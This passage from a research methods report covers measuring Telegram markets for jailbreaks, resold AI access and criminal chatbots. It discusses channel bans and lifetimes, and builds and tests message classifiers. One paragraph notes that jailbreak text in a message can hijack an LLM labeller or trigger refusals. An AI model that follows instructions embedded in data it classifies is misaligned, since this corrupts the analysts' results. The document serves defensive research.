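But this method depends on deception, which Marjanov and colleagues ruled out, and carries more legal risk than reading. It could also interfere with a police investigation. On a large scale, it would distort the market other teams are trying to measure, because fake customers inflate apparent demand and may drive sellers into vetted groups.

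The researchers had ethics approval and advice from a law professor, bought nothing and deleted the data afterwards. Checking each message limited them to just over 50 conversations. Newer models write more convincingly than GPT-4, but a person would still need to check each message, because that check was the study's main safeguard. For AI goods, contacting sellers is easiest to justify when a team needs to answer a specific question, such as whether a seller really holds a client's API key. A team that only wants to count sellers can usually do so from their advertisements.

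### How long channels last

The channels that Marjanov and colleagues followed were active for an average of 35 weeks. The shortest-lived 10% lasted less than a month, and the longest-lived 10% about a year and a half. These figures include channels that Telegram banned and channels that went inactive for other reasons.

The team had membership records for 783 of the channels that closed. In 592 cases, about three quarters, membership was highest in the last week of observation. Marjanov and colleagues believe these channels were growing when Telegram suddenly banned them. Only about 10% were already in clear decline.

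The same pattern would appear if an owner closed a thriving channel and kept the customers' money, so the pattern doesn't prove a ban. Membership was also at its peak in 76% of the channels that survived, so rising membership is normal and gives no warning of closure. The team also found no statistical relation between a channel's growth and its risk of closing. Private channels were no less likely to close than public ones.

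The strongest predictor of a channel's closure was Telegram's decision, announced in September 2024, to cooperate more with law enforcement. The risk of closure rose after the announcement and changed again in January 2025, when reports of more bans appeared. Part of this effect could come from the data collection, which began in August 2024. Every older channel in the collection had survived until then, so the earlier period looks safer than it was. Marjanov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only recent data, which reduces this bias, and the policy remained the strongest predictor.

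Membership growth also fell in January 2025. Marjanov and colleagues interpret this as a short shock caused by the news, after which the first departures prompted others to leave.

### Gateways, backups and new names

A gateway channel gives customers a fixed place to find a seller's current channel. It holds no stolen data itself, so it is less likely to be banned. In Marjanov and colleagues' collection, 74% of gateways were public, but 91% of the links in them led to private channels.

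Channels linked from a gateway lasted longer and grew faster, gaining about 25 members a day compared with nine for other channels. The team may have found linked channels earlier in their lives, when growth is quicker, so it also calculated growth over each channel's whole lifetime. Linked channels still gained ten members a day, compared with four for the others. Sellers who set up a gateway are probably better organised in other ways, so the gateway may explain only part of the difference.

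Some gateways contain a single message, which the owner edits whenever the link changes. A collector that downloads only new messages will miss the edit. In their regular collection, Marjanov and colleagues downloaded each channel's messages only until they reached one they already had, and they ran a full collection once a month. They also recorded changes to descriptions and pinned messages. For gateways, a team should download the whole channel at every visit and keep each version, because an old link may be the only evidence that two channels had the same owner.

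Nearly all the linked channels traded in stolen logins or infostealer logs, which are passwords and other data that malware copied from a victim's computer. Resold access is the closest of the three AI goods to this trade, so it is probably the most likely to involve gateways.

Sellers also prepare backup channels. Marjanov and colleagues describe a pair under the pseudonyms "Aardvark Cloud" and "Aardvark Cloud Backup". The main channel opened in July 2024 and had more than 2,000 members by January 2025. The backup opened in February with less than a tenth of the main channel's membership. In June, Telegram banned the main channel. Members moved to the backup, and its owner renamed it "Aardvark Cloud". Telegram banned the backup a month later, when it had just under 700 members, about 20% of the main channel's peak.

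A team that counts channels would count this one seller as two between February and June. If it identified channels by name, it could miss the June ban, because a channel called Aardvark Cloud existed before and after. Telegram's permanent ID numbers would distinguish the two channels, but an analyst would still have to record that they belonged to the same seller. The seller never rebuilt more than a fifth of its audience, so a correct record should show both the continuing business and its smaller reach.

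Marjanov and colleagues recorded 180 channels that changed their name or branding. Most did so only once, but one changed its name 18 times. Some of the new identities had no visible connection to the old ones.

Other channel operators try to avoid bans by disguising what they sell. Some use odd spellings, which also complicate keyword searches. Of 1,050 channel descriptions, 44 claimed an educational, research or role-playing purpose, and 53 addressed Telegram or its owner directly. In communities that share jailbreaks, a claim to be doing research may well be true, so collectors should neither trust it nor treat it as a sign of crime.

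### The cost of finding a channel late

The 35-week average gives a rough idea of how many channels a slow search will miss. If every channel has the same chance of closing each week, regardless of age, the share closed after *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−*t*/35). This formula predicts that 10% of channels close within 3.7 weeks and that 10% last more than 81 weeks, which is close to what Marjanov and colleagues observed.

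Nobody appears to have measured how long channels selling AI goods last, so the table also shows the result for channels that last half as long on average.

| Time from creation to discovery | Already closed, 35-week average | Already closed, 17.5-week average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4% | 8% |
| 1 month | 12% | 22% |
| 3 months | 31% | 52% |

If a team typically takes a month to find a new channel, about 12% of channels will have closed before the team reaches them, and better filtering cannot recover them. Finding a channel late is a much smaller problem if it is still open, because Telegram shows new members the channel's earlier messages.

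The true losses may be higher or lower than these estimates. The shortest-lived channels are the hardest to find, so the real average lifetime may be less than 35 weeks. But 276 of the 1,282 channels were still active when the study ended, so their full lifetimes will be longer than recorded.

Links to channels also stop working as they age. Ricaldi and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure rise by 46% a week for links from non-criminal contexts and by about 26% a week for links from criminal contexts. They suggest that criminal communities may recommend longer-lasting channels, although they acknowledge other possible explanations.

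If 20% of fresh pointers fail, the odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If those odds rise 46% a week, after four weeks they reach 0.25 × 1.46⁴, or about 1.14, and 53% of pointers fail. At 26% a week, the odds reach 0.63 and 39% fail. A team that follows only pointers from criminal contexts should plan for the lower rate, but even then it loses almost a quarter of its initially working links in four weeks.

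The 35-week average implies that only 11% of channels close over the same four weeks. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different collections, but it suggests that many failed links once led to channels that are still open. A broken link alone should therefore not be recorded as a closure.

### Telegram bans and forum seizures

Telegram bans far more communities than any team could follow. Hüseynzadə (2026), in *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025*, reports that the company blocked 44,085,169 that year. According to TASS, this was almost 2.7 times the 2024 total.

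Vedomosti's *Telegram заблокировал на 18,6% больше каналов и групп с начала 2026 года* (2026) reports 19.136 million bans in the first half of 2026, up 18.57% on a year earlier. Together, these figures give an estimate for each half of 2025. The table's most recent figure comes from Kommersant's *Telegram заблокировал свыше 700 тысяч групп и каналов с начала ноября* (2026).

| Period | Groups and channels banned | Average per day |
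|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 (estimate) | 16.1 million | 89,000 |
| Second half of 2025 (estimate) | 27.9 million | 152,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 19.1 million | 106,000 |
| Start of November 2026 (about eight days) | 707,000 | 88,000 |

The number of bans also varies greatly from day to day. Telegram banned nearly 543,000 communities on 1 January 2026, according to TASS. On 16 July it banned 56,447, according to RIA Novosti's *Telegram за сутки заблокировал более 56 тысяч групп и каналов* (2026). Ten days later it banned more than 210,000, according to Gureeva's *За сутки администрация Telegram заблокировала более 210 тысяч групп и каналов* (2026). A team that compares two weeks in July could therefore see activity fall because of a wave of bans.

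Telegram's figures don't show how much its bans affected criminal trade. At one point in 2026, it listed 24,954,440 bans for the year so far. Only 2.3% were for child sexual abuse material or terrorism, the two categories it reports separately, and it does not say how many of the rest involved fraud, stolen data or AI goods. A later count for the same year was 30,862,644. The totals also don't show how many sellers Telegram has removed, because a seller who keeps opening new channels can account for several bans.

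Forum closures are rarer but affect more people. When police seize a forum, all its boards go offline, along with the account histories that helped buyers judge sellers. In May 2024, the FBI seized BreachForums, a large forum for stolen data, but a site with the same name was running within weeks. Marjanov and colleagues list resistance to such takedowns as one possible reason for Telegram's popularity among criminals. A seizure may also give police the forum's records, including the accounts that researchers used to read it, which gives researchers another reason to keep the records that the Department of Justice recommends.

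### Telling a ban from a fall in activity

A team that follows a fixed list of channels will see activity fall even if the trade is stable. With an average life of 35 weeks, about 77% of the channels will have closed after a year. If sellers replace every closed channel and the team finds none of the replacements, its message count will drop by about three quarters.

Reconstructing the past from channels that are open today creates the opposite error. A collector who joins a channel can download its old messages, but not those of channels that have already closed. Only about 23% of the channels open a year ago would still be available, so a chart built from today's channels would make a stable trade appear to more than quadruple over the year. A team can make both mistakes in one chart if it downloads old messages at the start and then never adds new channels.

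To avoid this, a team needs to record which communities it could read each week as well as what it found in them. For every community, it should store the permanent ID, all names and descriptions, the date of the first message, the last known number of members, and the dates of the last successful visit and the first failed one. The exact time of closure is usually unknown, and Marjanov and colleagues place it between the last week a channel was active and the first week it was not.

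The reason for a closure is often unclear too, so the log should keep the observation separate from the explanation:

| What the collector observes | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An invite link fails | The link expired, or the community closed | Whether an account that has already joined can still read the community |
| An account loses access | Telegram banned the community, the owner deleted it, or an administrator removed the account | The exact error message, and whether another authorised account has access |
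| Posts stop, but the community remains | The seller moved, gave up or paused | The gateway, pinned message and description |
| The name changes, but the ID does not | A rebrand, or a backup becoming the main channel | Recent closures with a similar name |
| Many communities go silent together | A collection fault, a wave of bans or a network block | The collector's own error log, and channels on unrelated subjects |

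Xynou's *Russia blocked Telegram*, a report for the censorship-monitoring project OONI, presents evidence that many Russian internet providers began blocking the app as early as 20 March 2026. A fall in Russian-language messages after that date could mean only that users had trouble connecting, not that Telegram had banned their channels or that they were committing less crime.

When a new channel seems to replace a closed one, the analyst should record the evidence for the connection and how strong it is. A link from the seller's own gateway is good evidence, but a matching name is weak evidence because anyone can copy it, and the names of criminal chatbots are especially likely to attract imitators. The analyst should log a confirmed successor under the same seller number as the closed channel, so that a move between channels does not count as one seller leaving and another arriving.

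The log also allows a fairer comparison between weeks, using only the channels that the team could read in both. Suppose a team reads 100 channels that each post 50 messages a week, or 5,000 messages in total. Telegram bans 30 of the channels, and the next week's total is 3,500. The 30% drop comes entirely from losing the banned channels, because the other 70 posted 3,500 messages in both weeks.

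The comparison does not show what happened to the sellers in the other 30 channels. Some may have stopped selling, and others may be posting in channels the team has not found. The chart should show the number of readable channels next to the number of messages, and mark the 30 as missing rather than zero. If the team later finds the replacement channels, it can download their earlier messages to fill part of the gap.

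## Training classifiers to pick out the relevant messages

A team that follows thousands of channels soon has more text than it can read. Ricaldi and colleagues gathered 172 million messages in two weeks with TeleHunt. Teams use a classifier, software that assigns each message to one or more classes, to decide which messages an analyst sees. The classifiers built for DarkGram and TeleHunt score between 95% and 99% in their developers' own tests. But a classifier can do much worse on channels that were not in its training data, and neither of these two has a class for AI goods.

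### Building and scoring a classifier

Training a classifier starts with a codebook, a written guide that defines each class and gives examples, counterexamples and rules for borderline cases. Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), in *A Bulletproof Business?*, wrote one for Telegram advertisements for servers, proxies and other technical services that criminals rent. Four people labelled 500 messages and identified 48 types of service in 12 families. The team reduced these to six classes, then labelled another 300 messages to check that nothing new appeared. Under one rule, an advertisement for virtual servers also counts as "hosting" only if it explicitly offers general hosting too. Without that rule, two careful people could label the same advertisement differently.

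Two people then label the same messages independently to test whether the codebook is clear. Their rate of agreement can be misleading if a class is rare. In this study, the two labellers agreed on whether a message offered a proxy, a service that hides a user's internet address, for 243 of 250 messages (97.2%). But nearly all of those messages plainly had nothing to do with proxies. The published scores imply that one person marked 12 messages as proxy offers and the other marked only five of those 12.

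Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The formula is *κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each person had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For proxies, *pₑ* is (12/250 × 5/250) + (238/250 × 245/250), or about 0.934, which gives a kappa of 0.58. The other five classes scored between 0.74 and 0.98. The labellers then settled their disagreements, and the team added 11 more proxy messages because it had so few.

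BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, has already learned the general patterns of language from a large body of text. To fine-tune it, a team adds a final layer that scores each class, runs labelled messages through the model, and adjusts the model's internal values to reduce its errors. The team keeps some labelled messages out of training and tests the model on them.

Researchers usually report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%, lower than the ordinary average of 70%, because the formula gives more weight to the lower of the two figures.

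A single F1 score for several classes can be high even when the classifier does badly on the rare ones. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues used the large language model DeepSeek-V3 to look for signs of trustworthiness in messages, such as a warranty or an offer of escrow. Its F1 score was 0.94 on 500 messages that people had also labelled, but 431 of those messages contained no such sign, and the model recognised most of them correctly. The average F1 for the ten signs that did occur was only 0.73. AI goods are rarer still, so a team should report a separate score for each type.

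### DarkGram's 98%

For DarkGram, Saha Roy and colleagues had two people label ten random posts from each of their 339 channels. The labellers, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.78, judged 3,098 of the 3,390 posts criminal. The team added an equal number of harmless posts from an older archive of 317 million Telegram messages, then fine-tuned BERT on 70% of the combined set. On the remaining 30%, its F1 score was 98.4%.

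That test was probably too easy. The criminal posts came from large English-language channels in early 2024, while the harmless ones came from different channels and an earlier period. A model could do well by learning to tell the two collections apart, without learning much about crime.

The team's second test is more convincing. The team ran the model on all 64,801 posts from the criminal channels, and the model flagged 53,605 of them. People then checked 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged posts. The F1 was 97.8%, so the model could also pick out harmless posts within criminal channels. But these channels are unusual in that more than four-fifths of their posts were criminal, so the score may not carry over to a chat group where most messages are small talk.

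Results also varied by class. Pirated media scored 99.2% and stolen login details 98.1%, but pirated software scored only 88.7%. Saha Roy and colleagues attribute the lower score to the 32% of pirated-software posts that are files with no text for the classifier to use. Pirated software was the largest group, with 124 of the 339 channels.

File names could help classify posts that have no description. About a quarter of the posts in the login channels had none either, and the team's rule for those channels also used the names of attached files. The rule separated stolen passwords from session cookies (small files that keep a browser logged in) and was right in 199 of the 200 cases the team checked. A classifier for AI goods should therefore receive the file name along with the message, since a seller may post a set of prompts as an attachment with no comment.

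### Why TeleHunt's scores fall from 95% to about 72%

Ricaldi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT. One separates criminal messages from harmless ones, and the other assigns criminal messages to six market segments, such as fraud tools or personal data. They trained the first model on 285,895 messages from 228 criminal communities and an equal number of harmless messages. On held-out messages, the first model was 99.0% accurate and the second 95.5%.

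People then read up to 30 messages from each of 200 communities that TeleHunt had classified and chose each community's main segment. Their choices matched the software's labels for 74% of the communities found from dark-web seeds and 71% of those found from open-web seeds. This check concerned segments, so it should be compared with the 95.5% score, not the 99% figure. Ricaldi and colleagues report no similar human check of the criminal-or-harmless decision.

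The software labels a community by majority vote among its messages, which should have made it more accurate when judging whole communities. If it labelled each message correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the majority in a sample of 30 would be wrong for fewer than one in a billion communities. The errors must therefore be systematic, with many messages in the same community mislabelled in the same way.

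Unclear boundaries between segments explain some of this. Most disagreements were between cyberattacks and fraud tools, which overlap. Fraud tools and tutorials also overlap in the earlier trust-signals study, which defined the segments. Its codebook lists guides to stolen-card fraud under fraud tools, but its table of goods lists tutorials on the same subject under tutorials.

The training labels are probably a larger cause. Ricaldi and colleagues took segment labels from the trust-signals study, in which people and DeepSeek-V3 labelled whole channels by their main activity. The TeleHunt paper reports "inter-annotator agreement" with an F1 of 0.871 and a kappa of 0.843. The trust-signals study gives the same scores for DeepSeek-V3 against human labels on 50 channels. The two people in that study agreed more closely with each other (kappa 0.90).

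A large model therefore appears to have labelled many of the channels, and each message appears to have inherited its channel's label. Ricaldi and colleagues don't describe this step fully, but the earlier study covered only 167 communities, so some labels must have come from elsewhere. If messages did inherit their labels, "good morning" in a fraud channel counts as a fraud message. Messages from one channel could also appear in both the training set and the test set. The classifier could then score well by recognising a seller's username or daily advertisement, which wouldn't help it classify messages from a new community.

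Mistakes in the labels would also raise the test score. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right segment for 44 of the 50 channels. A model trained on DeepSeek-V3's labels would learn some of the mistakes, and the test would count them as correct.

The best estimate is that a classifier will correctly identify the segment of a newly found community 71% to 74% of the time. Each sample had only 100 communities, so the true rates could easily be eight or nine points higher or lower. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because people also disagree about some channels, though the two labellers in the trust-signals study agreed on 46 of 50.

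### Where AI goods end up in existing schemes

A classifier can only assign messages to the classes it has. The table shows where each AI good would probably fall under the two schemes' definitions.

| AI good | DarkGram | TeleHunt |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Hacking resources, or harmless | Tutorials, or harmless |
| Resold access | Stolen logins, or pirated software | Personal data, or digital piracy |
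| Criminal AI service | Hacking resources | Cyberattacks, or fraud tools |

Messages reselling access to AI services are the hardest to pick out. Ricaldi and colleagues classed stolen accounts for services such as Netflix as personal data and cracked software as piracy. Messages selling cheap ChatGPT accounts could fit either class, and in both they would be a tiny share of a much older trade. A count of personal-data messages would therefore not show whether sales of AI accounts had doubled.

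Some systems would discard relevant messages before classifying them. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system that monitors X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for new threats. It first removes short posts that contain no security-related terms, such as a malware name, a web address or the identifier of a known software flaw. This filter would probably remove a one-line offer of AI accounts that gives only a contact username. Any offer that passed would then have to fit one of four categories: phishing and fraud, malware, software vulnerabilities, or ransomware and state-backed hacking.

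### A label scheme for AI goods

A classifier for this trade needs a label for each of the three goods and should be able to assign more than one label to a message. The definitions below are a starting point for a codebook.

| Label | Apply it when the message | Do not apply it when |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Contains, offers, requests or discusses a prompt or procedure that gets an AI model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse | "Jailbreak" refers to a phone or games console |
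| Resold access | Offers, requests or discusses use of a commercial AI model through somebody else's key, account or relay server | The provider itself is advertising a discount, or an AI site is just one entry in a long list of stolen logins |
| Criminal AI service | Offers, requests or discusses a chatbot or tool advertised for crime | The tool is an ordinary AI product, or an uncensored model that nobody is promoting for crime |
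| Other AI | Mentions AI but none of the three goods | AI appears only in a username or link |
| Unclear | Is too short or vague to judge | The earlier messages in the conversation settle the question |

Everything else gets no label. The codebook also needs a rule for bundles. A criminal chatbot usually runs on someone else's model, so labelling every such advertisement as resold access would make the two labels almost identical. The hosting rule from *A Bulletproof Business?* can be adapted so that an advertisement also gets the "resold access" label only if the seller explicitly offers a named commercial model as part of the deal.

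Labellers should judge a message about an uncensored model by what the seller promises in it. Sending test requests to every model is impractical, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and a message classifier cannot send any. The same open model would count as a criminal AI service when someone sells it for writing phishing emails, and as "other AI" when someone recommends it for fiction.

A second set of labels should record whether the writer is offering the good, asking for it, posting it in full, discussing it or complaining about a seller. These labels separate interest from supply, which a count of "jailbreak" messages would combine. A fake offer should still be labelled as an offer.

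It is safer for a classifier to identify the product in a message, and for an analyst to judge whether a crime is involved, because many messages would fall in the middle of a scale from harmless to criminal. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label about 121,000 opening posts from a leaked forum database covering 2015 and 2016. The model marked 26% as criminal, 30% as benign and 41% as "grey", meaning that their legality or purpose depended on context. Among the published examples, a request for other people's video-game accounts was grey, while a giveaway of "cracked" accounts was criminal. Offers of cheap AI accounts would fall into both categories, often because of a single word.

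### Choosing the training examples

The harmless examples matter as much as the criminal ones. Hard negatives are messages that closely resemble the target but don't belong to it, and they should come from the same channels as the real offers. For AI goods, they would include:

- reposted news stories about WormGPT or a new jailbreak
- jokes about getting a chatbot to swear
- questions about which chatbot writes the best Python
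- investment scams that promise profits from an "AI trading bot"

If the harmless examples come from football and cookery channels instead, the classifier may learn that any mention of AI is suspicious.

The training set needs examples of each meaning of an ambiguous word. "Gemini" is a Google chatbot, a cryptocurrency exchange and a star sign. "Model" can refer to a phone or a person, and "prompt" can describe fast delivery. Most of the forum threads that Hughes and colleagues retrieved with such words predated ChatGPT. Old messages like these are an easy source of negative examples, but they shouldn't be the only source, or the classifier may learn to tell old messages from new ones.

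Real offers are so rare that finding them by random sampling is slow. Keywords can supply more training examples, but they distort a test. In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi and colleagues used keywords for each service to select 250 of their 261 labelled messages. Their keyword classifier achieved 98% recall on a held-out part of the same set. This is unsurprising, because offers without those keywords had little chance of being in the set. The test for AI goods should include messages chosen at random.

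A classifier can also miss relevant messages because it doesn't read their language. *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) examines an invite-only hacking forum where 80% of the paragraphs were in Russian and the rest in English. Some topics came up in only one of the two languages. A classifier that reads only English would miss the Russian paragraphs, including whole topics.

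One solution is to translate everything into English first. Mischinger and colleagues translated the Russian text with Google Translate and used software to group paragraphs with similar meanings. An English model run on the translations left about 451,000 of the 821,000 paragraphs ungrouped, compared with 487,000 for a multilingual model run on the originals. This advantage is small, and it doesn't show whether the translations were accurate.

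Translation is most likely to fail on slang. In *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime*, Valeros, Širokova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a large language model to translate the chats of a Russian-speaking hacktivist group, and found that the model captured nuances of the group's language. Nakano and colleagues instead have a large model write an English summary of each post, but a summary may drop the slang word that shows something is for sale. The team should keep the original next to any translation or summary, and report precision and recall separately for each language.

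Many sellers put their prices and product names in images. TIBlender extracts this text with optical character recognition and adds it to the post. A classifier for AI goods should do the same and mark which words came from an image, because misread characters can change a product name.

Routine cleaning can also destroy evidence. Ricaldi and colleagues removed links, emojis and non-standard characters before labelling. In the stolen-data channels that Marjanov and colleagues studied, some operators used odd characters to hide what they sold, and deleting those characters would leave gaps in the words that matter most. Converting lookalike characters to ordinary letters is better. Links should be kept, at least as domain names, because a link to an AI provider's login page may be the only sign of what an account is for.

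### Testing on later months and unseen channels

*A Bulletproof Business?* provides the best evidence of how much a classifier's score drops on new channels. Ricaldi and colleagues trained their classifier on messages from 11 communities that specialised in technical services, then applied it to 167 communities of all kinds. A person then checked new samples of the messages it flagged.

| Measure | Original held-out test | New messages, familiar communities | New messages, unfamiliar communities |
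|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages that offered any of the services | Not reported | 84% | 78% |
| Messages with every label correct | 80% | 56% | 31% |
| Precision for "hosting" | Not reported | 72% | 41% |

The classifier remained fairly good at recognising that a message offered a technical service, but became poor at identifying which one. The first column is not strictly comparable with the others, because the later samples contained only flagged messages. It is also based on only about 65 messages. Even so, a team that relied on the 80% figure would badly overestimate the accuracy of its counts for individual services.

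The person also checked 50 messages that the classifier had not flagged and found five that it should have. Ricaldi and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate of overall recall, but a rough calculation shows why the check is worthwhile. The classifier left about 909,000 messages unflagged. If 10% of those were offers, it missed about 91,000 and correctly flagged roughly 166,000, which gives a recall of 65%. Because the sample was only 50 messages, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 85%, compared with 92% in the original test.

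A classifier for AI goods should be tested on channels whose messages were not used in training. This is not enough if a seller posts in several channels. In the same study, one in eight advertising accounts was active in more than one community, including half of the ten busiest accounts. The team should therefore also put all of a seller's messages in either the training set or the test set, and remove near-identical copies of the same advertisement.

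A separate test should use messages from later months than the training data. For example, a team could train on messages from January to June and test on July and August. This would show how well the classifier handles AI products and slang that didn't exist in the training period. Ricaldi and colleagues recommend regularly labelling recent messages to detect such changes. If recall falls each month, the team can use the rate of decline to decide how often to retrain.

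New types of goods are harder to notice because no label exists for them. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026) describes a method that could help. Software groups forum users by their activity, then a large model reads text from 20 users in each group and suggests a theme. The researchers repeated this five times per group with different users, and one person checked the results. An analyst could run a similar process on the "other AI" messages every few months and add a class if a new product keeps appearing.

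The test set also has to be large enough to give a reliable estimate of recall. If it contains 50 genuine offers of resold access and the classifier finds 45, the measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Fifty offers for each type of good is a reasonable minimum, and 200 would be much better.

### Keywords, small models and large models

| Method | Cost | Privacy | Typical failure |
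|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Almost free to run, but need constant updating | Text stays with the team | Miss new slang and flag other meanings of a word |
| Fine-tuned small model | Needs labelled examples, then cheap to run | Text stays with the team | Learns the habits of its training channels |
| Large model on the team's own computers | Needs powerful hardware | Text stays with the team | Often less capable than the best commercial models |
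| Large model through a provider | A charge for every message | Text goes to an outside company | May misread the same kind of message every time, or refuse to label it |

In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi and colleagues compared keyword rules with a simple trained model that weighs words and two-word phrases by how distinctive they are. The keyword rules had higher recall (98% against 92%), but the trained model had higher precision (88% against 75%) and a higher overall F1 (0.90 against 0.85). The keyword rules did better when every class counted equally, which suggests that they are still useful for finding rare goods, for which a model has few examples to learn from.

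They also gave their codebook to three open models small enough to run on modest hardware, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models did very badly, with F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.40. One did not get every label right for any of the 261 messages, so the instructions or the output format may have been at fault as well as the model. Ricaldi and colleagues warn against applying the result to large models in general.

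Larger commercial models have done much better with a good codebook. *Using Codebooks to Detect Cybercrime Topics in Text Narratives* (Chai, Sun and Staddon, 2026) tested five Gemini and GPT models on complaints to a US consumer agency. Adding the codebook to the prompt raised average precision by 0.20 for impostor scams and 0.23 for identity theft. With the codebook, precision and recall both averaged 0.88 for impostor scams, while for identity theft precision averaged 0.83 and recall 0.94.

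Without the codebook, the models did worst on identity theft, probably because they applied the term more broadly than the legal definition the researchers used. "Jailbreak" and "criminal AI service" have equally loose everyday meanings, so a codebook should help with those terms too. But the complaints were written by members of the public trying to explain what had happened to them. Criminal advertisements are shorter, full of slang and sometimes deliberately obscure, so the models will probably score lower on them.

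The forum study by Hoheisel and colleagues is closer to the real task. GPT-4.1 chose the same label as a panel of four researchers for 83 of 100 posts. When the team had the model label another 100 threads ten times, the runs agreed with each other 95% of the time on average. The second figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake ten times.

Cost and privacy often determine whether a team uses a commercial model. Saha Roy and colleagues rejected commercial models because of privacy, price and speed. A team that sends every message to a provider pays to process the codebook with each one, and pays to reprocess the whole collection whenever it changes a definition. Messages from private channels may also contain stolen personal data that the team has no right to pass on.

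A large model used for labelling receives each message as part of its prompt, so when a message contains a jailbreak, the model may follow it instead of the codebook, or refuse to respond. The software should therefore accept only the listed labels as answers and send anything else to a person. Recording a refusal as "no AI goods" would discard some of the messages the team is looking for.

Combining the methods avoids many of these limits. In a teacher-student arrangement, a large model labels a few thousand messages, and a small model learns from those labels and then processes everything else cheaply. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) applies this to security posts on X, and TeleHunt's training labels seem to come from a similar process. For AI goods, keywords and random sampling could supply the messages to label, and the large model could recheck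 whatever the small one flags. This still leaves false alarms when the goods are rare, so a person should read the final selection.

People should label the test set without seeing the large model's answers, or the small model will earn credit for copying its teacher. Labels may also be corrected later, as when Chai and colleagues changed 38 of their 1,357 impostor-scam labels after reviewing them during the experiments. Rechecking only the cases where the model disagreed with a person can raise the model's score but never lower it, so a team should also recheck a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

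## How much is left after filtering, and what trends it supports

When a subject is rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly irrelevant messages. Suppose a team runs one on a million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) concern AI misuse. If the classifier flags 98% of the relevant messages and 1% of the irrelevant ones, it will flag 980 relevant messages and 9,990 irrelevant ones, a precision of 9%. A team that counted every flagged message as AI misuse would report about 11 times the true number.

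Precision equals *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of irrelevant messages that the classifier flags. At a base rate of 0.1%, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would add only 20 relevant messages, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 irrelevant ones. To reach 90% precision, the classifier could flag only about one in 9,200 irrelevant messages.

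Few teams could tell whether their classifier is that good. If it makes no mistakes on 2,000 irrelevant test messages, the team knows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.15%. At a rate of 0.15%, precision in this example would be only 40%.

### Adding a second filter and a human reader

The table shows the same million messages passing through a second filter that keeps 90% of the relevant messages it receives. Reading times are based on 15 seconds per message.

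| Stage | Relevant | Irrelevant | Precision | Time to read everything left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% | 4,167 hours |
| First filter | 980 | 9,990 | 9% | 46 hours |
| Second filter, passing 5% of false alarms | 882 | 500 | 64% | 6 hours |
| Second filter, passing 30% of false alarms | 882 | 2,997 | 23% | 16 hours |

A team should test the second filter on messages that the first has already flagged. The first filter's false positives are mostly hard negatives, and the second filter will wrongly flag many of them too. If the 5% figure came from testing on ordinary messages, it doesn't account for this.

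A person who reads the remaining messages can remove nearly all the false alarms, but can't recover the 118 relevant messages that the two filters discarded. Recall has fallen from 98% to 88%.

False alarms also distort trends. If the number of relevant messages doubles to 2,000, the first filter flags 11,940 messages instead of 10,970, a rise of only 9%. If the number of relevant messages stays at 1,000 but a change in slang or news raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, the number of flagged messages rises by 46%.

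Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the team knows their rate almost exactly. With 10,970 flagged messages, a false-alarm rate of 1% implies 1,000 relevant messages, but a rate of 0.9% implies about 2,000. Reading a random sample of the flagged messages every month is safer. If 45 out of 500 are relevant, the filter has caught about 990 relevant messages, with a 95% range of roughly 750 to 1,300. Samples of this size can show that the number of relevant messages has doubled, but they can't detect a 20% increase.

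### A Telegram dataset: 145,349 messages and 743 indicators

In *CTI Dataset Construction from Telegram*, Arikkat, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) collected indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as a malicious web address or the hash of a malware file. They narrowed about 150 public channels to 12 that were active, in English, and discussed threats in technical detail. These channels supplied 145,349 messages from January 2023 to February 2025.

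A BERT classifier marked 99,340 of the messages as relevant. Software then extracted 188,290 possible indicators and checked them against the US National Vulnerability Database and VirusTotal, a service that scans files and addresses for malware. This left 86,509 indicators that the paper describes as malicious.

Of these indicators, 85,766 are CVE numbers, the public reference numbers for known software flaws. A CVE number isn't malicious, and finding it in the database confirms only that the number exists. A flaw may also be counted more than once if several channels announced it. The other 743 indicators are 417 full web addresses, 200 IP addresses, 125 domain names and one file hash.

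The choice of channels explains most of this. Nine of the 12 are news or alert feeds, including those of two security news sites, and they supplied 96% of the messages. The other three belong to hacktivist groups, which attack websites for political reasons, and supplied 5,727 messages and 124 of the 743 indicators. One news site's channel supplied 133 indicators, so some of the "malicious" addresses may be false alarms or examples from news stories. The collection could help a company keep up with new software flaws, but it contains little criminal conversation.

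The classifier's accuracy of 96.6% comes from a test with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages. If it misclassifies both kinds at the same rate, then in a collection where 0.1% of messages are relevant, about 3% of the messages it flags as relevant would actually be relevant.

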